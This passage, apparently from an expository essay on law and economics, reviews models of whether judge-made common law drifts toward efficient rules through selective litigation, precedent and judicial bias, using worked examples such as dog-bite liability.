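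Miceli also concludes that a stronger habit of following precedent changes only the speed of improvement. If judges reconsider a rule in only one of every ten cases that reach them, both kinds of change become ten times rarer and the long-run share stays the same. In the first row of the table, the share then takes about 34 periods to move halfway to 75 percent, instead of about 3. That conclusion holds if litigation rates stay fixed, but in Miceli's accident model they don't. Stronger precedent makes victims less likely to win under a no-liability rule, which discourages them from suing, so it can change the long-run share as well as the speed.

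### When another lawsuit strengthens a bad rule

In the chain, each decision is a fresh choice between two rules. Landes and Posner thought this left out the most important feature of the common law, which is that judges follow earlier decisions. They criticized Rubin's model for the same reason. In it, a victory for the efficient rule replaces the old law, while a defeat has no effect. They argued that one efficient decision is unlikely to displace a hundred inefficient ones, and that a defeat adds another inefficient precedent.

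They assumed instead that every decision shifts the balance of precedents slightly toward the side that won. Suppose that existing precedents give the efficient side only a 30 percent chance of winning. The railroad and the insurer would then expect a trial to make the law slightly worse and raise their combined costs, so they would settle. If the efficient side had a 70 percent chance, they would expect a trial to improve the law, which might be worth the expense. So if both parties have equal interests in the future and agree about the odds, they litigate only where the law is already mostly efficient. Those areas of law improve, while inefficient rules elsewhere go unchallenged and people keep obeying them.

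This still supports Rubin's conclusion that the law improves on average, but not his claim that people mainly litigate bad rules. Landes and Posner themselves doubted the result about dormant rules. They thought it probably came from assuming the parties agree about the odds of winning, when disagreement is likely the main cause of litigation. As precedents age, it becomes harder to predict how a court will apply them, so a long period without litigation may itself lead to new lawsuits.

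Landes and Posner's objection to Priest is more damaging, because the parties in his model do disagree. If people litigate inefficient rules more often, and judges follow precedent, most of the extra lawsuits will reinforce those rules. Efficient rules will also gain support, but more slowly, because people litigate them less. Landes and Posner illustrate this with two equal groups of disputes. On a scale where higher is more efficient, the average balance of precedents starts at 0.25 in one group and 0.75 in the other, then moves to 0.125 and 0.80. The extra litigation of inefficient rules therefore makes the law less efficient overall, lowering the average from 0.50 to about 0.46.

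The seriousness of this problem depends on how judges weigh precedents. Take the earlier example of seven decisions on a bad principle and three on a good one. If the next court has a 70 percent chance of following the seven, the expected share of good decisions after its ruling is still 30 percent. Another lawsuit makes the balance harder to shift later but doesn't, on average, worsen it. If courts instead follow the majority 90 percent of the time, the expected share falls to about 28 percent after the next ruling and keeps falling as cases accumulate. Landes and Posner argue that appeals courts want the law to be consistent and will tend to discard the weaker line of precedents, which is a reason to expect something like this decline.

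New York's experience with *Bard* supports both sides of the argument. The court's refusal to make an exception for dogs strengthened the rule, as Landes and Posner would expect, but the exceptions it did make became a reason to overrule *Bard*. A lawsuit can strengthen a bad rule in the short run and also produce evidence against it, and neither Priest's model nor Landes and Posner's allows for this.

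Landes and Posner concluded that earlier writers had "overstated" the tendency toward efficiency. They called their finding disappointing because they still believed that much judge-made law was efficient, and they now had no explanation for why. This was a considerable concession from Posner, whose work had started the search for an explanation.

### Rules that depend on one another

All of these models let a court change one rule without affecting the others. Kenton Yee dropped that assumption in a simulation first described in 2001. *Introduction to Spin & Lattice Models in the Social Sciences* (Yee 2018) explains the model. Each precedent has an efficiency score between 0 and 1. At each step, people litigate the precedent with the lowest score, and the court gives it a new score at random.

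Yee first considers independent precedents. A bad rule goes back to court until it gets a better score, and a good one is safe as long as a worse one exists. Stauffer and Newman (2001), in *Dynamics of a simple evolutionary process*, worked out the result exactly for a large number of rules. If τ is the number of rulings so far divided by the number of rules, the lowest score is about τ / (τ + 1). The worst rule scores 0.5 after one ruling per rule, 0.9 after nine, and 0.99 after ninety-nine. With 5,000 rules, reaching 0.99 takes 495,000 rulings. Progress slows because a random ruling is less and less likely to beat the worst remaining rule. When that rule scores 0.9, finding a better one takes ten attempts on average.

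In Yee's model, the law approaches perfection even though judges choose at random. Similarly indifferent judges left a quarter of the rules inefficient in Cooter and Kornhauser's model. The results differ because Yee's litigants always find and challenge the worst rule in the whole body of law, and never sue over a good one. This is a very generous assumption, since real litigants only know about the rules that affect them.

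Yee then links the precedents by arranging them in a circle. Each time a court rules on one, its two neighbors also get new random scores. This models how a rule can become more or less efficient because the law around it has changed. For example, new traffic laws may alter how well the standard of reasonable care works without changing the standard itself.

Suppose the worst rule scores 0.3 and its neighbors score 0.9 and 0.95. The court's ruling might raise the worst rule to 0.8 but lower the neighbors to 0.2 and 0.6. The rule that now scores 0.2 is litigated next, and that ruling changes the scores of its own neighbors. Yee found long quiet periods broken by bursts of litigation that spread through a whole area of law. Individual rules' scores kept rising and falling even after the overall distribution had settled.

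The linked model is mathematically the same as a model of biological evolution that the physicists Per Bak and Kim Sneppen proposed in 1993. *On extinction and survival of the discrete Bak-Sneppen model on arbitrary graphs* (Popov and Volkov, 2025) reports a recent proof that, when the number of sites is large, their scores are spread evenly between about 0.66 and 1 in the long run. In Yee's terms, the average efficiency of the law rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, then levels off. Links between rules have the same effect as a higher r in Cooter and Kornhauser's formula, because good rules keep changing even when nobody has challenged them.

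Whether this matters for real law depends on how closely rules are connected. Stauffer and Newman saw no strong case for such links between court decisions, while Yee considers them essential. Yee seems right that they exist, since the New York rule on animals had to fit with the general law of negligence and with separate rules for farms and veterinary clinics. But changing one rule usually alters connected rules only a little, whereas the model gives them random new scores. The model therefore probably exaggerates the damage, and 0.83 is not an estimate for any actual legal system.

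Popov and Volkov also study a simpler version in which each rule is either good or bad and every new score is good with the same probability, which gives an idea of how much better than random the judges would have to be. Each ruling gives new scores to a bad rule and its two neighbors. If each new score is good with a probability above two thirds, fewer than one of the three rules is bad on average, so rulings remove bad rules faster than they create them. Earlier work that Popov and Volkov cite shows that a probability above about 42 percent is enough for the share of bad rules to approach zero as the circle grows. If the probability is low enough, good rules become rare, however long the process continues. The same calculation suggests that judges need to be more reliable when each rule has more neighbors, because each ruling then has more chances to make another rule worse.

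## Who brings the lawsuits, and which way that pushes the law

Selective litigation improves the law only if the people hurt by a bad rule challenge it. They did in the example of the railroad and the crop insurer, because each company represented everyone on its side and expected many more fires, but most disputes are less evenly matched.

Suppose an insurer covers most of the delivery vans in a state, and the vans injure pedestrians every year. A rule makes the insurer pay for the time relatives spend nursing a victim, at $10,000 a case. The insurer expects 200 such cases, so the rule will cost it $2 million. If an appeals court is equally likely to keep or drop the rule, a challenge is worth $1 million to the insurer, and it will spend $100,000 on lawyers to bring one. Once a court has dropped the rule, a victim who wanted it back would have to spend at least $20,000 for an even chance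 of winning $10,000, so no victim tries and the law stays as the insurer prefers.

Litigation removed inefficient rules in the railroad example, but here it removes rules that cost the insurer money, so every rule ends up favoring the insurer. This improves the law if the rule that favors the insurer is also the efficient one, but makes it worse if paying for nursing would have led the insurer to demand better-trained drivers.

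Rubin finds this drift toward repeat players in the English law of nuisance, which protects people from a neighbor's smoke, noise and smells. At the start of the nineteenth century, both sides were usually landowners, either of whom might be the victim next time, and victims could easily get a court order. By the end of the century, the polluters were mostly industrial firms with a lasting interest in the rules, and the law had come to favor them. Rubin admits that the change may have been efficient, since people might have accepted the smoke in return for the benefits of industry.

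His best example of balanced interests is a collision between two insured cars. An insurer is as likely to cover the injured driver as the careless one, so it gains little from a rule that only shifts costs between them. The same company could therefore improve the law on collisions between cars while distorting the law on accidents involving pedestrians.

Sometimes neither side expects another case. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the legal scholar Marc Galanter (1974) mentions two parents fighting over custody of their only child. They care intensely about the verdict but have little reason to pay for a precedent that would help the next family, so he expected few appeals and few test cases in such fields. Rubin's model implies that such people never litigate. That is plainly too strong, since parents do go to court over custody, but any effect they have on the rule is accidental.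 Selection could still work as Priest describes if a bad custody rule raised the stakes enough to send more families to trial.

### Choosing which cases become precedents

Galanter contrasted repeat players with "one-shotters", such as accident victims and divorcing spouses, who seldom go to court. Repeat players keep better records, know the court staff and can lose a case now and then without much harm. They can also choose which disputes become precedents, by settling the cases they might lose and litigating the ones likely to produce rules that favor them. A one-shotter who needs money will usually take the settlement, since they don't expect to be in court again to benefit from a precedent.

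Suppose the law on nursing costs is unsettled and the van insurer faces ten claims. Eight come from sympathetic victims who each have a 70 percent chance of winning at trial. The other two come from victims who ran into the road drunk and each have a 20 percent chance. If all ten cases went to trial, the victims would win six on average. But the insurer settles the eight strong claims and tries the two weak ones, so it can expect to win 80 percent of the cases that reach a judgment. A later judge who follows precedent will then tend to rule for insurers, although victims had the stronger case in eight of the ten disputes.

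Galanter takes a real example from Stewart Macaulay's 1966 study of American car manufacturers, whose former dealers were suing them under a new statute requiring good faith. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted favorable interpretations of the statute for future cases. It fought the cases where the facts were bad for the dealer and settled the rest. The federal government was also selective, taking to the Supreme Court only about a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs.

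This control has limits. Galanter noted that few lawsuits involve disagreement about what the rule is, and that judges' training and outside ideas also shape the law. A repeat player's employees may pursue their own interests, as when an insurer fights a large claim because nobody on the staff wants to be responsible for paying it. Depoorter and Rubin also describe Depoorter's argument that unusually generous settlements attract publicity and become benchmarks, which makes it harder for the next defendant to pay less.

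Resources may matter even when the judge is neutral. In Hübert's model (*Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, 2019), the loser decides whether to appeal, and a trial judge who is anxious enough to avoid reversal favors the side with more resources. Researchers disagree about how much repeat playing affects results in practice. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* reports that a large body of research confirms that repeat players are relatively successful, while *A Classic at 25* (1999) objects that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing itself was important.

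### Lawyers with interests of their own

An accident victim may go to court once, but the victim's lawyer goes regularly. Galanter doubted that specialist lawyers could do for one-shotters what a legal department does for its company. Such lawyers saw each client once, earned small fees and handled cases in bulk, so they had little incentive to look beyond the case in hand.

Twenty years later, Rubin and the economist Martin Bailey argued that victims' lawyers had shaped modern American tort law, the law of accidents and other civil wrongs. As Depoorter and Rubin summarize the argument, these lawyers gain when awards rise and when people can sue on more grounds. They also gain, though their clients do not, when the law is uncertain and lawsuits are expensive. Their national association let them share winning arguments.

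Bailey and Rubin saw no comparable force pushing against broader liability. Defendants care mainly about the case at hand and have trouble organizing, partly because of antitrust law. Defense lawyers earn more when liability expands. Consumers are too scattered to act together. Even insurers, who want to pay as little as possible on current claims, can sell more insurance when the risk of being sued is greater.

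This predicts a drift toward victims, whereas the van insurer example predicted a drift away from them. Both predictions follow from the principle that law moves toward the side with a lasting interest, so the principle predicts little until someone has measured how strong and how well organized each side is. In *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, Zywicki (2003) notes that scholars have used litigants' demand for favorable rules to explain both the law's earlier efficiency and its later move away from efficiency. Rubin attributes the reversal to cities, literacy and telephones, which made it easier to organize. His explanation is at least testable, because it predicts that the law changed most where organizing became easiest.

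Plaintiffs can also push the law in one direction even when they have no interest in future cases. Depoorter and Rubin describe a model by Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi in which plaintiffs can choose where to sue. If only half the judges would extend liability in borderline cases, plaintiffs bring those cases only to that half. All the new precedents on such cases then extend liability, and the other judges are expected to take them into account.

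### What courts never find out

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in *Biases in the Evolution of Legal Rules* (1992) that judges would go wrong even if they wanted efficient rules and litigants had no particular advantage over one another, because the existing rule affects which disputes judges see. In a passage quoted in Barzel's *Dispute and Its Resolution* (2000), she pointed out that courts learn only from litigants who chose to do something the rule already covers. People who changed their plans because of the rule don't appear in court.

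Suppose a hundred farmers let their neighbors swim in their ponds, until a court holds that a pond owner must pay for any drowning unless a lifeguard was on duty. Eighty farmers can't afford a lifeguard and fence off their ponds. The other twenty run large campsites, where a lifeguard adds little to the cost. Every later drowning case comes from one of these twenty. A judge who carefully weighs costs and benefits will find each time that a lifeguard was well worth having, and will never hear about the loss to the other eighty farmers and their neighbors.

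More litigation doesn't help, because a thousand cases from the campsites contain no more information about the closed ponds than ten do. Because judges all draw on the same cases, averaging their views doesn't help either, though Cardozo hoped it would. A court could learn more from a neighboring state that never adopted the rule, which is an advantage of having many separate court systems, provided they don't all copy one another.

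Barzel, an economist, accepts that judges see a biased sample of cases and are unlikely to be the source of efficiency. But he thinks the selection of cases helps clarify contract law. When the law is clear, the parties know what a court would do and have no reason to sue. When it is unclear, they may sue, and the ruling clarifies the law for everyone with a similar contract. This is a good reason to expect the law to settle. Whether it settles on a good rule matters less in contract law than in accident law, because people making a contract can agree to different terms.

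### If uncertainty brings cases to court

Seven years after his article on inefficient rules, Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein published another explanation of why disputes reach trial. They argued that the cases that go to trial are mostly those whose outcome is uncertain.

Suppose courts treat driving faster than about 40 miles an hour on a certain road as careless. A victim hit by a car doing 60 will almost certainly win, and one hit by a car doing 25 will almost certainly lose. Both sides know this, so they settle or the victim drops the claim. If the car was doing 41, the victim might estimate a 75 percent chance of winning while the driver puts it at 30 percent. As in Priest's earlier model, the two sides can end up at trial when their estimates differ that much, but they rarely differ that much unless the result is uncertain.

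Tried cases therefore cluster around the line. If both sides have the same amount at stake and are equally well informed, each wins about half of them. If courts moved the line to 30 miles an hour, the cluster would move too, and each side would still win about half. So an even split of wins at trial doesn't show that a rule is balanced, let alone efficient.

This is a problem for the selective litigation argument. An efficient rule with unclear boundaries may produce more trials than an inefficient rule that everyone understands. If uncertainty alone brings rules to court, and good rules are as uncertain as bad ones, then p equals r in Cooter and Kornhauser's formula. The long-run share of efficient rules is then q, the chance that a judge picks the efficient rule, and litigants have no effect on it. If efficient rules tend to be vaguer, selection lowers that share. For example, if judges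 choose at random and people litigate 30 percent of efficient rules in each period but only 10 percent of inefficient ones, the long-run share of efficient rules falls to 25 percent.

That calculation probably overstates the problem, because a trial challenges a rule only when the law itself is uncertain, not when the dispute is over a fact such as how fast a car was going. Priest's older argument is also still partly right, since larger stakes can turn the same disagreement into a trial. And a bad rule may become uncertain because it is bad, as *Bard* did once New York's judges began making exceptions to it.

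The result also changes if one side knows more than the other. Hylton (2005), in *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution*, argues that the law can then come to favor the better-informed party without any effort by judges. Depoorter and Rubin use malpractice as an example. A doctor who knows the treatment was careless settles, while one who knows it was sound goes to trial. Courts therefore hear a great deal about good medical practice, and the rules come to specify in more detail what counts as careful treatment. This may well be efficient, but it depends on whether doctors who know they were careless are willing to pay.

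### Organizing the people who lose

Defenders of selective litigation can reply that some scattered losers can still challenge a rule if a lawyer will take a share of the winnings instead of a fee in advance. Under the old fellow-servant rule, an employee hurt by a co-worker's carelessness could not recover from the employer. Galanter cites a 1967 study by Lawrence Friedman and Jack Ladinsky, which described how injured workers with no other way to get compensation gradually weakened the rule by suing repeatedly. This can work when each injury is serious enough for a share of the damages to pay a lawyer, and when courts give victims some hope of winning despite the rule.

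A class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims, can make small losses worth suing over. If a false advertisement costs each of 10,000 buyers $50, none of them will pay $60,000 to sue. Together they have lost $500,000, and even a one in five chance of recovering it is worth $100,000. Posner favored class actions for this reason. They require claims similar enough to try together, someone who notices the harm, and a court willing to hear the case. Rubin suggests that courts long disliked class actions because nobody had enough at stake to keep litigating for a rule that allowed them.

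Class actions may also help victims more than they change the law. A company facing a claim larger than its total assets has a strong reason to settle even if it will probably win. Galanter quotes an opponent of class actions, who cites a leading plaintiffs' lawyer as having seen nothing "so conducive to settlement" as a court's recognition of a class. A settlement may get the buyers their money back, but the rule changes only if one of these cases reaches a judgment.

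Losers can also form a lasting interest group. Rubin credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with the point that law may come to favor whichever side can organize more easily, regardless of efficiency. Small groups with large individual stakes usually organize more easily than large groups with small ones. The reply therefore works best when the losers are few or already belong to an organization such as a union, and when both sides can organize roughly in proportion to what they stand to lose. Otherwise a new group replaces one bias with another. Rubin adds that groups provoke opposing groups, as when the National Right to Work Legal Defense Foundation formed to fight unions in court. Even if the two sides balance, much of what they spend is wasted.

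Public-interest organizations can represent people who could never organize or pay for a lawsuit themselves. The NAACP, the American civil rights organization, fought racially restrictive covenants, which barred the sale of homes to Black buyers. It chose clients whose cases would advance the cause and became the repeat player, often against less experienced neighborhood associations. This strategy requires steady funding and clients who will refuse a good settlement. A lawyer for the poor in New York complained that the welfare department could end a test case by paying off the client. His answer was to bring a thousand cases, which the department could end only by changing its practice. Depoorter argues that even when sympathetic plaintiffs lose, they may attract enough attention to make a legislature act, although the improvement then comes from a statute rather than a court.

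A better rule may also do little for the people it is meant to help if they don't use it in court. Galanter cites a study of Detroit's landlord-tenant court after tenants gained new defenses against eviction, including the landlord's failure to meet his obligations. Many tenants probably had a valid new defense, but they raised one in only 3 percent of cases, and landlords got everything they asked for in 97 percent.

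## Whether judges' biases cancel out

Litigants can challenge a rule in court, but a judge has to choose what replaces it. Posner thought that judges tend to choose efficient rules. As Zywicki summarizes the argument, appellate judges learn little about the parties as people, and ethical rules bar them from cases in which they have money at stake. Almost by default, they weigh the two conflicting activities against each other, such as keeping dogs and delivering mail. Posner added that nineteenth-century judges were utilitarians and would have considered efficiency a proper goal.

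Zywicki doubts that the common law becomes efficient because judges prefer efficiency. He argues that many judges visibly care about who gets what, and that a steady preference for efficiency can't explain why the law would be efficient in one century and less so in the next. He also questions whether even a well-meaning judge knows enough to design an efficient rule.

### Judges who mean well but know little

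Cooter, Kornhauser and Lane (1979), in *Liability Rules, Limited Information, and the Role of Precedent*, argued that courts can find an efficient standard of care without knowing in advance what it is. Suppose the law requires dog owners to have a three-foot fence, and most owners build one that high. The bites that reach court then involve dogs that jumped a three-foot fence. A judge can ask whether another six inches would have been worth the money, without knowing whether the ideal fence is four feet high or six. The court raises the standard slightly, owners comply, and the next cases provide evidence about the next six inches. Cooter and colleagues modeled this process with differential equations and showed that it has a single stable resting point, which is efficient.

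This works if the people who follow the rule still bring useful evidence to court. It would not help the judge in the earlier farm pond example, because that judge never hears from farmers who fenced off their water. A survey on FindLaw mentions a broader objection by the economist Mario Rizzo, that judges would need far too much information to make the law efficient. Rubin replied that the same criticism might apply to all of economics.

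*A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti 2010) models a court that wants the right rule but has limited time, so it investigates some cases fully and applies precedent mechanically in others. In the model, the law ends up as a mixture of efficient and inefficient rules. More inefficiency remains when a full investigation takes more effort relative to the harm of a mistake.

### Two judges and a dog

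Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, ask whether the law improves even if judges don't mean well. In their model, each judge favors either dog owners or bite victims.

In their model, two facts determine whether an owner should have used a leash: how aggressive the dog is and how crowded the place is. Each fact has a value between 0 and 1, and all combinations are equally likely. A leash is worth using if the two values add up to at least 1. So a pit bull can run loose in an empty forest, but even a golden retriever should be on a leash in a playground.

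The first case to reach an appeals court raises only the question of the dog's temperament, and judges can rule only on facts that come before them. The first judge chooses a threshold, A, and makes owners liable if their dogs are at least that aggressive. This rule gets some cases wrong because it ignores the place. For example, a dog with an aggressiveness of 0.3 should be on a leash in the most crowded 30 percent of places, but if A is 0.5, its owner is never liable. Adding up all such mistakes, the rule wrongly excuses the owner in A²/2 of cases and wrongly makes the owner pay in (1 − A)²/2. The total error rate is

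½[A² + (1 − A)²].

A judge who dislikes both mistakes equally picks 0.5, which gives an error rate of 25 percent. A judge who strongly favors owners might pick 0.9, which gives 41 percent.

Later, a case raises the question of crowdedness. The second judge must respect A but can distinguish the precedent by setting one crowdedness threshold for dogs below A and another for dogs above it. Doing so has a personal cost, because the judge has to do more research and writing and may attract criticism. Let B be the threshold that the second judge would have chosen in the first judge's place. After the second ruling, the error rate is

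½[A² + (1 − A)²] × [B² + (1 − B)²].

The same bracket appears twice because the first rule splits the original problem into two smaller copies, one for calm dogs and one for aggressive dogs, and the second judge has the same bias in both. If both judges are moderate, the owner of a calm dog is liable only in the most crowded quarter of places, and the owner of an aggressive dog is liable everywhere except the emptiest quarter. The table gives the results for this and other pairs of judges.

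| First judge (A) | Second judge (B) | Errors after first ruling | Errors after second ruling | Owner wrongly excused | Owner wrongly liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 25% | 20.5% | 20.25% | 0.25% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 41% | 20.5% | 10.25% | 10.25% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 41% | 33.62% | 0.41% | 33.21% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 41% | 33.62% | 33.21% | 0.41% |

The second ruling reduces errors in every row, even when both judges are strongly biased. But the second judge alone determines which side the remaining errors favor. The ratio of wrongly excused to wrongly liable owners is B² to (1 − B)². When a second judge with B = 0.9 refines a moderate precedent, the ratio goes from even to 81 to 1. Gennaioli and Shleifer accept that the eccentricities of judges don't balance in this sense.

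The law may therefore get worse even when judges make fewer errors. In the second row, the share of cases in which a careless owner escapes liability rises from 12.5 to 20.25 percent. If excusing a careless owner does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as penalizing a careful one, the second ruling makes the law worse overall.

The improvement also depends on how Gennaioli and Shleifer define bias. Their judges dislike all mistakes, including those that help the side they favor. After a moderate first ruling, a judge who cares only about sparing innocent owners will excuse everyone with a calm dog, but will still hold owners of aggressive dogs liable in the more crowded half of places, because this harms no innocent owner. This leaves the error rate at 25 percent. A judge who simply wanted owners to win would excuse every owner, raising the error rate to 50 percent.

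### Why change helps on average

Any single refinement may be harmful, but Gennaioli and Shleifer prove that refinements help on average if judges find it easy enough to change the law. They call this the Cardozo theorem, after Cardozo's remark about the attrition of diverse minds.

Suppose a third of judges have an ideal threshold of 0.1, a third 0.5 and a third 0.9. After the first ruling, the average error rate is 35.7 percent. The second judge comes from the same group, so bias does no more damage on average the second time, and the new fact removes some errors. The average error rate across all nine combinations of judges falls to 25.4 percent. A judge who favors owners will sometimes undo a rule that favored victims, which may do harm, but the opposite is equally likely.

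Although the theorem is named after Cardozo, the improvement comes from the second fact, not from a clash of views. Two rulings by moderate judges who agree completely produce the best result in the table. Disagreement helps only by giving judges a reason to revise a rule. In the model, a judge gains more from revising a rule made by someone with different views, because the revision replaces the other judge's bias as well as adding a fact.

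For this reason, judges who disagree somewhat can produce better law than judges who all agree. Suppose a judge will change the law only if the gain exceeds 0.07 in the model's units. A moderate judge gains only 0.0625 by refining another moderate's rule, so if all judges are moderate, none of them changes the law and the error rate stays at 25 percent. If half the judges prefer a threshold of 0.4 and half prefer 0.6, a judge gains 0.078 by revising a rule from the other camp. Eventually one does, and the error rate falls to 13.5 percent. Further disagreement makes the law worse again, because stronger biases produce more errors.

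The effort of changing the law can also deter unbiased judges more than biased ones. *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer 2005), an earlier version of the work, gives an example in which the second fact is whether the victim provoked the dog. In the example, pit bulls are so dangerous that their owners should always be liable, while owners of golden retrievers should be liable only if nobody provoked the dog. The first judge dislikes dogs and makes all owners liable. Then a golden retriever bites a man who kicked it. An efficiency-minded judge would excuse only owners of provoked golden retrievers, but might decide that such a small improvement isn't worth the effort. A judge who loves dogs and dislikes people has more to gain from changing the rule, and excuses owners of provoked pit bulls too. The new rule may do more harm than the original.

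Reaching the best possible rule of this kind is much harder than improving on average. All judges must be unbiased, changing the law must take little effort, and the two kinds of error must do equal harm. The last condition is needed because the best starting point for a two-fact rule is always 0.5. If wrongly excusing an owner does three times as much harm as the opposite mistake, an unbiased first judge, who knows only about aggressiveness, will sensibly choose 0.25. Later judges have to respect that choice, so the final rule does 25 percent more harm than if the first judge had chosen 0.5, even though no judge made a mistake.

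Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that judge-made law should work best in areas where there is room for change but judges don't disagree too strongly, and they suggest contract and corporate law as examples. That seems reasonable, but their basic model, which uses dog bites as its example, assumes that every fact judges add to a rule is relevant to whether leashing the dog is worthwhile.

### When judges overrule each other

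The companion paper, *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer 2007), is much less optimistic. Its judges are still biased, but they can replace the old threshold with their own instead of adding a second fact. A judge does this if the precedent is far enough from his or her ideal to justify the effort.

If overruling takes little effort, judges in each of the three groups, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, replace every rule that a different group made. If it takes more effort, the two extreme groups still overrule each other, but moderates don't think either extreme is bad enough to be worth overruling. The law then swings between 0.1 and 0.9 forever, unless a moderate decided the first case. If overruling takes a great deal of effort, the first rule stays in place. The average error rate is 35.7 percent in all three situations, and it doesn't fall as courts decide more cases,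 because judges are as willing to replace a good rule with a bad one as the reverse.

One exception is when unbiased judges find it easier to change the law than biased ones do. Able judges might be fairer and more respected by their colleagues, which would make overruling easier for them. Unbiased judges would then replace extreme rules, and extreme judges would not think it worth the effort to replace the unbiased judges' rules. The law would settle on the efficient rule even if only a few judges were unbiased, as long as the others weren't too extreme. But zealots may well be the most willing to put in the work, which would make the law less stable.

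Selective litigation doesn't make the law converge on efficient rules in this model. Gennaioli and Shleifer assume that the parties know which way the appeals court leans, and that someone who loses under a precedent appeals when the court is sympathetic. Parties are then as likely to challenge an efficient rule before a biased court as an inefficient rule before a fair one. Litigation makes the law as unstable as it would be if nothing discouraged judges from overruling precedents, because with so many dog owners and victims, one of them will eventually appeal to a court that is willing to overrule.

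This result is less damaging to Rubin and Priest than it first appears, because it assumes that the same amount of money is at stake under good and bad rules and that the parties care little about the future. Rubin's argument depends on parties who care a lot about the future. Gennaioli and Shleifer accept that such litigants would challenge inefficient rules more often and so improve the law. But they argue that the law would still not settle, because someone will eventually challenge every efficient rule before a biased court. They also suggest that far-sighted litigants may be rare where overruling is common, since litigants have little reason to spend much on a precedent that the next court will probably discard.

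New York's courts used both methods on *Bard*, first making exceptions to it and then overruling it. The decision to overrule was unanimous, so it looks more like a court correcting a mistake than one faction replacing another's rule. One such decision can't refute a model about divided courts, but it suggests that overruling is most useful where judges have come to agree.

### Small steps

In both of these models, a small change in the law burdens a judge as much as a large one. *Stare Decisis*, by Fernandez and Ponzetto (2010), assumes more realistically that larger changes are more burdensome. Judges have to write opinions explaining how their decisions fit with earlier ones, and a greater departure from precedent takes more explaining. Each judge therefore moves the law only part of the way toward the rule he or she prefers.

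If c measures how quickly the cost of explaining grows, the new threshold is

(c × old threshold + judge's ideal) / (1 + c).

With c at 4, each ruling gives 80 percent of the weight to the old threshold and 20 percent to the new judge's ideal. Suppose half the judges want 0.1 and half want 0.9, and the first rule is 0.9. After ten more rulings, the threshold is 0.54 on average. Each judge still pushes it one way or the other, but in the long run it usually stays close to the middle. The average error rate is then about 27 percent, compared with 41 percent if the same judges could overrule each other freely.

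This is much closer to what Cardozo had in mind. The courts have learned no new facts and no judge is moderate, yet the rule is more moderate than any of them because following precedent preserves a little of what each past judge wanted. A higher c makes the law steadier but slower to recover from a bad start. It takes about three rulings to halve the average distance from the middle when c is 4, and about seven when c is 9.

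Gennaioli and Shleifer derived the same equation in their paper on overruling but concluded, more pessimistically, that the law never reaches the efficient rule unless all judges are unbiased. Fernandez and Ponzetto emphasize that the law gets closer to that rule on average. Both are correct, so it matters whether the claim is that the law settles on the best rule or only that it improves.

Fernandez and Ponzetto also warn that judges can distinguish a case by a fact that has nothing to do with efficiency, such as the color of the dog. Suppose judges had to respect the old threshold strictly but could add irrelevant facts with a fixed amount of effort. A biased judge could then announce that color matters and set the color thresholds so that no owner is ever liable. Later judges would have to respect that ruling too, so the law would permanently lose the information earlier rulings had added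 about aggressive dogs. If judges were biased enough and the effort was small, the law would eventually make either every owner liable or none.

Gennaioli and Shleifer answer that a biased judge gains more from using a relevant fact than an irrelevant one, because the relevant fact also makes the rule more accurate. This holds only until the relevant facts run out. Fernandez and Ponzetto answer instead that real courts don't reach such extremes because they treat precedent less rigidly. They cite American judges who extended manufacturers' strict liability one product at a time, with separate exceptions for soap, hair dye, dog food and fish food. None of these distinctions had much to do with efficiency, but each moved the law only slightly, and later courts could build on them.

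When judges reason by analogy, their biases can also average out across areas of law. In 1896 a New York court held a steamboat company as responsible to a passenger as an innkeeper is to a guest, because a steamer was in effect a floating inn. Fernandez and Ponzetto show that linking two areas this way makes both rules steadier, since more judges contribute to each. But if boats and inns need different rules, both areas settle on a compromise that suits neither, even if judges are unbiased on average.

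### When judges lean the same way

These models assume that judges are biased in both directions. Gennaioli and Shleifer divide their biased judges equally between those who favor owners and those who favor victims, as do Fernandez and Ponzetto. This balance is an assumption about who becomes a judge, and nothing in the legal process produces it.

Adding facts reduces the number of errors even when the judges' biases don't balance. In the last row of the table, both judges favor owners, and the error rate still falls from 41 to about 34 percent. But nearly 99 percent of the remaining errors favor owners, as they did before the second ruling. A hundred judges with the same bias would be no more likely than two to correct the imbalance.

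Gradual change has the same limitation. If three-quarters of judges want a threshold of 0.9 and a quarter want 0.1, the law still settles around the average of their views, but that average, 0.7, is the wrong threshold, and the long-run error rate is about 30 percent. Gradual change also makes the bias harder to notice, because the rule is steady and looks more moderate than the one most judges want.

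Litigants might correct a bias that judges share by challenging the bad rule often enough. Miceli combines litigants' challenges and judges' bias in one model, and the earlier example of victims who sue over dog bites shows how easily the balance can shift. In that example, victims won 80 percent of trials under strict liability and 20 percent under no liability. Miceli's model gives those odds if half the judges favor victims, half favor owners, and a judge who dislikes a precedent follows it 60 percent of the time. No liability produces slightly more trials, so judges replace it slightly more often, and in the long run 56 percent of places have strict liability.

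Now suppose that 60 percent of judges favor owners. A victim's chance of winning under no liability falls to 16 percent, the level at which no victim in the example goes to trial. Judges still hear cases under strict liability and sometimes overturn it, so it eventually disappears everywhere. A shift of one judge in ten is enough because the bias affects both what judges decide and which cases they hear. The exact numbers depend on the example, but the effect is plausible wherever victims consider their chances before suing.

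Miceli (2009), in *Legal Change*, concludes that binding precedent is desirable because it can keep biased judges from driving the law away from efficiency. This is compatible with the Cardozo theorem, in which the law does better when judges can change it easily, because the two results apply to different circumstances. The law benefits from freedom to depart from precedent when judges' biases are balanced and new facts keep appearing, and from restraint when the existing rule is good and most judges dislike it. But precedent restrains fair judges as well, so it also protects a bad rule that biased judges have already made.

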